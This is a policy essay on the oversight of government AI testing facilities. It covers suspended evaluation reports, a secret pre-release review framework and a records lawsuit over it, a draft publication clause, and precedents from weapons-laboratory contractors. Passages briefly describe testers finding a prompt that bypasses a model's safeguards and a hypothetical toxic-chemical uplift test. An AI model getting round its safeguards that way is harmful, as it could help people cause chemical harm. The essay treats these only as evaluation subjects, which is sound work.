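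A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* explains. Those sources said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said on the record only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

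No written instruction appears to have become public, but members of both parties took the report seriously. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

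The halt was partial at first. CAISSI and AISI still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they tested in July. In August, Khanna complained that CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research altogether. A partial halt may be harder to notice than a total one, because regular reports on foreign models can make a facility look open while it publishes nothing about domestic ones.

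Meanwhile, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe it. The official conceded that some things were unclassified, but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

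The public knows the framework's contents only from people who attended briefings the next day. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. They also said the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, log their access, and involve several officials in each review.

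The White House did not respond when asked why the framework was secret, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. National security is a serious reason to withhold parts of the framework, but the ongoing changes are a weak one, because officials could publish a dated version and replace it when the rules changed.

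### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued the agencies on 1 September.

By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026) subtitled *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that every record it had found was exempt. The office had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

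The reply came with a list of the 30 records, which run to 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds:

- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of official deliberations and advice.
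- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the programme's legal authority. It withheld the draft as confidential deliberation and advice.
- Messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access, 46 pages in all. The government argues that the names come from confidential customer lists.

These are better evidence than the anonymous briefings because they show that the framework exists, how long it is and why the government says it must stay secret. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet the White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. A judge could ask to read the document privately and decide. As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on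 the government's reasons.

### The White House and CAISSI

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials were answering informally to a White House office. The report relied on two former officials, whom the AP did not name because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

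Critics feared the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. The sources described a reporting line and did not say anyone had changed a result. But an informal arrangement is very hard to investigate, because a phone call may leave no record for a court or auditor to request. The operator of a contractor-run facility should accept instructions about a finding only in writing and from a named official of the sponsor.

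### One official with two jobs

In the Federation of American Scientists memo, Mingyan Liu complains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it. This slightly overstates the director's power, because the order makes three departments responsible for the benchmark and tells the director to consult others. But all of those others are in the executive branch, and none is required to publish a disagreement.

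Suppose the threshold is 60 solved tasks out of 100 and a new model solves 62. If the director then raised the threshold to 65, the model would no longer be covered, and nobody outside the process could tell whether the change was a technical improvement or a favour. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Liu proposes using existing research centres as outside assessors. As a simpler precaution, the sponsor could file each threshold with an outside board before testing starts and explain any later changes. The threshold could stay classified, and the director could still make the decision.

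Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital or a small software company could then learn why it did not get early access to a model that its competitors were using to fix their security flaws. The partners' names could remain secret if publishing them would expose a developer's customers.

### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If testers publish a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards before the developer fixes the problem, anyone could use it. Attackers could also use a list of software flaws the model found, or the part of a chemical recipe it explained unusually well.

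Even if a facility publishes only that one model is much better than others at making toxins, a criminal could use that to choose which one to steal or misuse. This risk is probably small for a public model, because a criminal could try several. Buyers, hospitals and other governments have more to gain from the finding, because most of them cannot run the test themselves.

None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy made nearly the same distinction in its request. If the procedure stays secret, companies that missed the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about.

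The Hugging Face break-in shows how much organizations can publish about a dangerous event. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and METR published its own investigation the same day. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that outside researchers were now working on this kind of failure without knowing whether the government's framework tested for it. Two groups could spend months on the same problem, or each could assume the other was handling it.

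### Four ways to publish a dangerous finding

Suppose a facility tests whether a model can help people make a toxic chemical. Untrained people complete 15 percent of the steps with a search engine and 60 percent with the model when its safeguards are off. The testers also find a prompt that gets past the safeguards in three of ten attempts. The operator signs the risk finding on 18 March, and the developer plans to release the model on 25 March.

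| Method | What the public learns | What stays secret | How a sponsor could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a classified annex | The model gives untrained people substantial help with a toxic chemical, and users can get past its safeguards | The chemical, the steps and the prompt | Move the important facts into the annex |
| Release after 90 days | Nothing until 16 June, then nearly the whole report | The chemical and the steps | Extend the delay |
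| Fixed public rating | "Chemistry: high", on the day of release | Everything else | Move the boundary between two ratings |
| Automatic notice to eight legislators | Nothing | Everything, except from the eight | Brief them late or too vaguely |

The summary is the most useful of these for a reader making a decision, such as a university considering buying the model. It is also the easiest to weaken. Someone can change "the model gives substantial help" to "the model has some chemistry knowledge" without denying the result.

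It makes sense to delay publishing the prompt, because the developer can fix the weakness in the meantime. Security researchers commonly give software companies a similar period before they describe a flaw in public. But the main finding should not be delayed, because people would otherwise use the model for almost 12 weeks before they learned about the danger.

A rating is hard to dilute because it is one word from a short list. The facility should define each word in advance, for example that "high" means the model lets untrained people do most of a dangerous task they could not otherwise do. Sponsor pressure will then concentrate on models near a boundary. A model just below "high" will look much safer than one just above it, even if the difference is two lucky attempts, so the facility should note in the summary when a result was close.

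Notifying legislators reveals the most, but to the fewest people. In the United States, the notice could go to eight members of Congress, the chair and the senior minority member of two committees in each chamber. Including the minority matters because its members have less reason to protect the administration. The eight may not be allowed to discuss what they read, and few of them could judge a chemistry evaluation without expert help. But they could still ask the sponsor why a model with a severe finding was going on sale, or hold a closed hearing.

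The facility should combine the methods. It should publish the rating on the day of release and the summary a few weeks later, withhold the prompt until the developer has fixed the weakness, and send the full finding to the legislators immediately. The recipe and the name of the chemical might stay secret for good.

The facility should keep a public register of every model it has tested, including those with no published report. Without a register, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means that the facility never tested the model or that the sponsor blocked the finding. If sponsors blocked four of 20 reports, the register would show four tested models with no report.

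### Public access to an operator's records

Records that government testers create are normally agency records, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to its exemptions. Because an operator is a private organisation, the Act does not apply to it directly, even if the government pays for everything it does. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data belonging to federally funded medical researchers were not agency records because the agency had never obtained them, even though it had the right to demand them.

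Congress later extended the law to records that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf for records management. That would cover an archive the operator runs for the sponsor, but it might not cover an evaluator's working notes or the logs of an attempt that does not appear in the final report.

The contract can largely determine which records the public can request. Under the Department of Energy's regulations, if a contract makes records the property of the government, the public can request them even while the contractor holds them. An AI testing facility's contract should make logs, prompts, drafts and correspondence with developers government property, and its sponsor should adopt a rule like the Department's. A state university that runs a facility may also have to answer requests under its state's law. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act covers information that a contractor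 holds on behalf of a public authority.

A government sponsor that owns the records may claim the right to decide who sees them, so the contract should give the operator a permanent licence to keep copies and publish from them. An enforceable right to publish can make a contractor more independent in this respect than a government unit, where civil servants usually have to follow a minister's decision not to publish. The operator has that right only if the contract includes it. Defense Department contracts have commonly required written approval before a contractor releases even unclassified information, and a sponsor that copied such a clause would remove this independence.

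Even when the law covers a record, a request is a slow way to get it. The backlog of requests reached an all-time high in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. A developer could release several models in that time. Protect Democracy had to sue to get an answer in 84 days, and the answer was a refusal. The exemptions are also broad. An agency can withhold a developer's commercial secrets, and courts have often let agencies treat a consultant's advice as an internal document. Requests are useful for learning, years later, what went wrong, but the public needs findings while deciding whether to use the model.

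### A draft publication clause

The clause below assumes the facility has an outside board to oversee the sponsor, like the one proposed earlier. Its numbers are judgements, and a sponsor could change them without losing the main protections.

1. Rating. The operator publishes a risk rating for every model it tests, on the day the developer releases the model or 45 days after the operator signs the risk finding, whichever comes first. If the operator signs the finding on or after the day of release, it publishes the rating on the next working day. It may use a code name for an unreleased model.
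2. Summary. Within 20 working days after the rating, the operator publishes a summary of the question, the method, the result, the main uncertainties and any dissent by staff.
3. Review. The operator sends the draft summary to the sponsor when it signs the finding. The sponsor has 10 working days to ask for deletions. If it does not reply, the operator publishes the draft.
4. Grounds. The sponsor may delete only properly classified information, details that would materially help someone cause harm, trade secrets and personal data. It may not delete anything to avoid embarrassment, to protect sales or exports, or because it disagrees with the conclusion.
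5. Reasons. For each deletion, a named official states the ground in writing and explains why a smaller deletion would not be enough. The operator marks the gap and publishes the reasons, leaving out any secret they contain. The sponsor may not add or reword anything.
6. Appeal. The operator, or anyone who worked on the test, may appeal to the outside board within two working days. The board decides within five. Its decision is final except on classified information, where the head of the sponsoring agency must answer it in writing within five more working days. The operator publishes the undisputed text on time.
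7. Notice. On the day it signs the finding, the operator sends the complete version to the eight legislators through a secure channel. It later sends them any deletions and the reasons.
8. Audit. The operator keeps the complete and published versions for ten years. The board and the legislature's auditors may compare them at any time.
9. Reprisals. The sponsor may not reduce the operator's fee, budget or contract term because the operator published something that this clause allows.

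In the example of the toxic chemical, the rating "high" would be published on 25 March. Suppose the sponsor waits until 1 April, the last day of its review, and asks the operator to delete the name of the chemical, the prompt and the words "substantial help". The clause allows the first two deletions but not the removal of "substantial help". The operator would have until 5 April to appeal, and the board would have to decide by 12 April, ten days before the summary was due. By then the rating would have been public for more than two weeks, so the sponsor would gain little by removing "substantial help".

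The developer could also use the grounds for deletion, by asking the sponsor to call an awkward result a trade secret. The requirement for written reasons should discourage this, because deleting a model's score is harder to justify than deleting details of its internal design. The board should also publish a yearly count of deletions by ground. If 30 of 40 summaries had text deleted as trade secrets, the legislature would have good reason to ask what the facility was protecting.

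The ban on reprisals will be hard to enforce because a sponsor can always give another reason for a budget cut. Multi-year budgets help, as does requiring the sponsor to explain to the board any cut made within a year of a disputed finding. The operator could still lose the next competition for the contract without learning why.

Classification is the largest gap in the clause, because a contract cannot stop an official from using a legal power to classify. If the sponsor classified the rating itself, an operator that published it could face prosecution. The operator would then have to print "withheld" in the register, with the date and the official's name if it lawfully could, and rely on the legislators. The ban on deletions to avoid embarrassment follows the 2009 executive order on classified information, which barred officials from classifying anything to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment.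 But officials mostly judge their own compliance with such a rule.

Only a law could close this gap. It could require ratings to be public unless the agency's head personally certified that a specific rating would cause serious harm, told the eight legislators why, and renewed the certificate every 90 days. The sponsor is most likely to accept both the law and the clause before the first test, when nobody yet knows which finding it will want to hide.

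## Replacing the operator or taking the facility back

As a last resort, a sponsor can take the contract away from an operator. The sponsor needs this power in case the operator is unsafe or dishonest, but could also use it to remove an operator whose findings it dislikes.

The threat of replacing the operator has usually been weak at the US weapons laboratories. Few organisations can run a plutonium laboratory, so the sponsor may find nobody better, and the work has to continue while it looks for a replacement. DOE (2026) lists the University of California as a partner in the companies that run Los Alamos and Livermore. Nearly all the staff also keep their jobs when the operator changes, so losing the contract hurts the parent organisations far more than the people who do the work.

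### Two changes of operator at Los Alamos

The University of California lost sole control of Los Alamos after several troubled years. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022) reports 16 accidents serious enough to investigate between fiscal 2003 and 2005. In 2004 the laboratory suspended work after several problems, including the mishandling of classified information and a laser accident that partly blinded a student. The Department of Energy opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 a new company took over, with the university as one of its four partners.

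The company running Los Alamos had a seven-year contract and could earn up to 13 more years through good ratings. Under its management, the plutonium facility shut down and a waste drum burst. To earn another year for fiscal 2015, it needed a rating better than "satisfactory" in all six categories. It met that standard in five but scored 49 percent in operations, where it needed 51 (Tabirian, 2016, *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year*). In May 2015, an electrical explosion had left a worker hospitalized in critical condition.

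The narrow miss is a little misleading. GAO notes that the operator had failed to earn an extension four years in a row, and that NNSA then revoked every extra year it had previously awarded.

Tabirian valued the lost years at $17 billion to $19 billion, most of which was money for running the laboratory. GAO gives this operator's maximum fee as 2.5 percent, so the partners lost up to about $450 million in fees. That is roughly eight times the 2014 fee cut, so losing a contract can be a severe penalty.

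The replacement was also slow. The decision became public in December 2015, but the old operator stayed until the autumn of 2018, partly because NNSA needed an extra year to finish the competition. The laboratory's director told staff that the laboratory was bigger than the contract. It did continue under the next operator, which again included the University of California as a partner.

### Safety under Triad

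The third operator, Triad, belongs to the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation. No losing bidder challenged the award (Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*). A University of California executive said that removing the profit-seeking mindset had been key to keeping the university on the team (Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*).

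NNSA changed the contract as well as the operator. It added a clause requiring a better safety culture, cut the fixed fee from 2 percent of the laboratory's costs to 1 percent, and raised the maximum at-risk fee from 0.5 to 1.275 percent. In 2014 most of the old operator's fee had been at risk, so the fee terms must have changed before that operator left. NNSA expected the lower fees to save $76.1 million over ten years, about 0.3 percent of the contract's cost, but its estimate left out the $12.4 million cost of the changeover.

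The new contract also replaced earned extensions with five option years. Under the old system, NNSA had to commit to extra years well in advance and was bound by them even if performance fell. Now it could wait until 60 days before each option year to decide whether to exercise it.

GAO found improvements in Triad's first three years. Under the old rules, staff rarely labelled a safety problem as medium or high risk because doing so created so much extra work. Triad removed some of the required steps. Managers reported incidents in which they themselves were at fault, and NNSA officials thought the laboratory was finding more problems before they caused harm. Triad had also nearly cleared a backlog of criticality evaluations. About 300 of the more than 400 evaluations had been noncompliant.

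But some old failures recurred. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that Triad's safety analysis for the plutonium facility did not cover every chemical reaction possible in some of its waste. The same kind of omission had contributed to the 2014 accident. In February 2021, titanium welding shards briefly burned in a waste drum at the facility. Officials who studied the building said efficiency still came before safety in some of its operations.

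GAO relied heavily on NNSA and Triad for this account, and both wanted the change of operator to succeed. The laboratory was also expanding fast, which could have caused accidents under any operator. Even so, it is fairly clear that Triad improved the laboratory's procedures and its openness about problems sooner than it changed how people worked on the plutonium floor. Many of the people on that floor had worked for the previous operator.

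In December 2022, six months after GAO's report, NNSA exercised all five option years of Triad's contract at once, almost 11 months before the first would start (NNSA, 2022). This extended the contract to October 2028 and gave up most of the flexibility NNSA had gained. NNSA's most important reason was "the immediate need for continuity", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Extends Triad Management & Operating Contract*. Defense Daily reported that it was the third such bulk extension for a weapons site that year.

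NNSA rated Triad "very good" overall for fiscal 2025, seven years after the change of operator. Triad had restored a plutonium recycling process that the laboratory lost in 2013 and delivered a new warhead core almost three months early. But NNSA found that workers in the plutonium facility repeatedly failed to follow operating procedures, and that it could not consistently rely on Triad's assurance system. Triad was also late in telling NNSA's local office about drone incursions and some unplanned releases to the environment.

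### Lockheed Martin's campaign to keep Sandia

An operator can also try to prevent competition for its contract. Sandia Corporation, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, had run Sandia National Laboratories since 1993. The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 the company used federal contract money to lobby Congress and federal officials to extend its contract without competition. In August 2015 the company agreed to pay about $4.8 million to settle, with no finding of liability.

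If the allegation was right, the government was paying for a campaign to stop it from looking for a better operator. The settlement was less than a fifth of the company's fee for a single year. Lockheed Martin eventually lost the contract, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017.

The contract to run an AI testing facility should forbid the operator from spending public money on winning an extension, and require it to publish a list of its meetings with legislators and officials about the contract. These rules should not apply to staff who tell a legislator about a danger.

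### Two British laboratories return to public control

Britain has taken back two laboratories from private operators, for different reasons. One is the National Physical Laboratory, which keeps the country's measurement standards. The outsourcing company Serco ran it from 1995 until the end of 2014, when the government took over the operating company and brought in the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. Ministers wanted stronger ties with academic research, and they did not blame Serco for a safety failure.

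Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco owned the consortium that ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the consortium's contract several years early, because it wanted simpler arrangements and more direct control over investment. It took ownership of the establishment in July 2021. Earlier in 2020, the National Audit Office had reported that a new warhead assembly building was more than six years late and would cost £1.8 billion instead of £734 million. The auditors also criticised the ministry, whose contract had left the taxpayer with most of the financial risk.

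In both cases, the government took over the company that employed the staff, so scientists and technicians kept the same employer under a new owner. At the weapons establishment this took eight months from the announcement, compared with almost three years at Los Alamos.

The two cases show that a government can take back a specialised laboratory without rehiring its workforce, but they are not good evidence that public control improves safety. No similar laboratory stayed with its contractor to serve as a comparison, and the weapons establishment kept its old buildings and its demanding warhead programme.

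### The end of Natcast

The Commerce Department, which would sponsor the proposed National AI Laboratory, removed Natcast, the nonprofit operator of a national semiconductor research centre, in 2025. The CHIPS Act of 2022 had told the department to establish the centre, and the Biden administration decided that an independent nonprofit should run it. A committee appointed by the department chose the trustees, who received a 250-page guidebook with draft bylaws and set up the nonprofit in October 2023. On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president, the department agreed to pay Natcast up to $7.4 billion to run the centre for ten years.

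That August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast that the agreement had never been valid (Lutnick 2025). He argued that a federal agency may not create a corporation to do its work unless a law specifically allows it. He also objected that former Biden officials filled Natcast's leadership, and that the agreement limited the government's right to end it. Most federal contracts have a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end the contract whenever it chooses.

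The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel supported him in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). It concluded that an agency cannot avoid the law by having private citizens sign the founding papers. It also pointed out that the CHIPS Act expressly created a nonprofit for the Energy Department but not for Commerce.

*Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) gives another account, from people who had overseen Natcast. They said its independence was meant to protect long-term research from yearly budget politics. One former board member thought that Commerce, which could veto any of its programmes, had too much control. The sources were anonymous and some had helped to build Natcast, but the Justice Department acknowledged in its own opinion that it had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was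 legal, which supports them on one important point.

Natcast laid off most of its staff, and the government cancelled funding for three planned research facilities. One former official expected that many companies, having spent years on a project that disappeared, would avoid any replacement.

The legal objection is serious, and signing a ten-year agreement in an administration's last week was bound to look like an attempt to constrain the next one. But Lutnick gave no example in his letter of Natcast misspending money. He could also have asked Congress to authorise Natcast, or moved its work to an existing nonprofit. A future operator has reason to worry that strong contractual protection lasted only seven months.

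A sponsor that wants a new nonprofit to run an AI testing facility should therefore get a law that specifically authorises it. Hiring an existing university or nonprofit would avoid this problem. The law that requires this authorisation also restricts agencies from acquiring corporations, so an American sponsor would probably need permission from Congress to take over an operating company as Britain did.

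### A court stops a removal

The National Science Foundation tried to take a supercomputing centre away from its nonprofit operator, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR). UCAR, a consortium of universities, has managed the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) since 1960. In December 2025 the White House announced that it would break up NCAR. The foundation asked for public comments by 13 March on moving NCAR's supercomputer to another operator, but told UCAR on 12 February that it had already decided to move it.

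UCAR sued, and on 1 June 2026 Judge Richard Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer. He found no evidence that the foundation had ever complained about UCAR's management (Zhang, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (2026)). He also thought the real motive might have been the president's dispute with Colorado, where the research centre is based. Officials had publicly criticised the centre's diversity policies and its climate "alarmism", but the foundation did not make those arguments in court (Axios, *Judge blocks NCAR lab transfer* (2026)).

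The ruling lasts only while the case continues, and in August an environmental group filed another lawsuit over the planned closure of the whole centre (Kusnetz, 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). Some of the damage came before any transfer, as UCAR had lost 24 employees by June, including eight who worked directly with the supercomputing systems. An AI testing facility with 60 staff could stop functioning after losing half as many.

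The foundation's case was weak because it had given no reasons. A more careful sponsor could find some, since every laboratory has late reports and minor safety violations. Requiring a reason is therefore useful only if someone outside the sponsor can check whether it is true and serious enough to justify the decision.

### An exit plan for an AI testing facility

An operator will take the threat of removal seriously only if it believes the sponsor could carry it out. Suppose an operator has five years left on a contract that pays it a $3 million annual fee. If it thinks a serious failure would bring a 5 percent chance of removal, its expected loss from that failure is $750,000 in fees. If the sponsor has a replacement ready and the chance is 40 percent, the expected loss is $6 million.

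The sponsor also needs smaller remedies, because otherwise it will put up with a mediocre operator for years:

| Remedy | When the sponsor might use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order | The operator closed a containment fault without checking the repair | It has 30 days to show that the repair works |
| Partial halt | A cyber test ran with an unapproved connection | Cyber tests stop and other tests continue |
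| Loss of fee | The operator began a test without a required barrier | It loses some or all of that year's fee |
| New managers | The same fault returns after two correction orders | The operator replaces the responsible managers within 60 days |
| Loss of one activity | The operator runs chemistry tests well but cannot contain cyber tests | Another organisation takes over the cyber tests |
| Removal | The operator hid an incident or falsified a risk finding | The interim operator takes over |

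The Department of Energy has set a precedent for taking away just one of an operator's activities. After the waste accident, it moved the cleanup of old waste at Los Alamos to a separate contract, while the main operator kept the rest of the laboratory.

The contract should list the causes for removing the operator: hiding an incident, falsifying results, deliberately breaking containment rules, taking money from a developer, repeatedly failing to fix a dangerous fault, and becoming unable to do the work, for example through bankruptcy. The sponsor should never remove an operator for an unwelcome finding. The sponsor should give its reasons in writing, and the operator should have 20 working days to answer. The outside board should then publish its view of the facts before the head of the agency decides. The sponsor can stop dangerous tests at once in an emergency, so it does not need to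 rush the removal.

Federal contracts normally let the government terminate them for convenience, so the law that creates the facility would have to limit that right. The legislature should still be able to close the facility for any reason, because a public body that nobody can close is not accountable.

A one-year contract would make the operator afraid of its sponsor, and a ten-year contract might make it complacent. A five-year term seems a reasonable compromise, with the sponsor publishing its renewal decision in the fourth year. The sponsor should not grant two terms at once, even if it wants continuity.

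Public ownership of the test sets, logs and software helps in a changeover only if the sponsor also holds up-to-date copies of them and of the network designs. Agreements with developers should name the facility as the tester, so that a new operator does not have to negotiate access again. A departing operator should return all unpublished test questions but keep its licence to publish completed findings after the contract ends. Otherwise, a sponsor could suppress a finding by removing the operator that made it.

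The new operator should offer jobs to all staff except the managers responsible for the failure, on the same pay and with their years of service recognised. The sponsor could also pay a bonus of two months' salary to those who stay for six months. For 60 people on an average of $200,000, this would cost at most $2 million. Staff who stay will also keep their old habits, as happened at Los Alamos, so the new operator should watch each team run its usual tests before allowing it to run dangerous ones.

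The sponsor should choose an interim operator before the facility opens, probably an existing research centre with cleared staff, and pay it to keep a small team familiar with the facility. The team should be able to take control within 30 days and run low-risk tests while the sponsor holds a competition for the permanent contract. Dangerous tests should wait until the interim operator has passed the same containment checks as any other operator. The interim operator might exaggerate its predecessor's faults to win the contract, so it should have no part in the decision to remove an operator. It should still be allowed to bid, because there will be few other candidates.

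Once a year, the interim team should spend two days at the facility and try to run an ordinary evaluation using only the sponsor's copies of the software and records. If the team fails, the sponsor cannot yet replace its operator.
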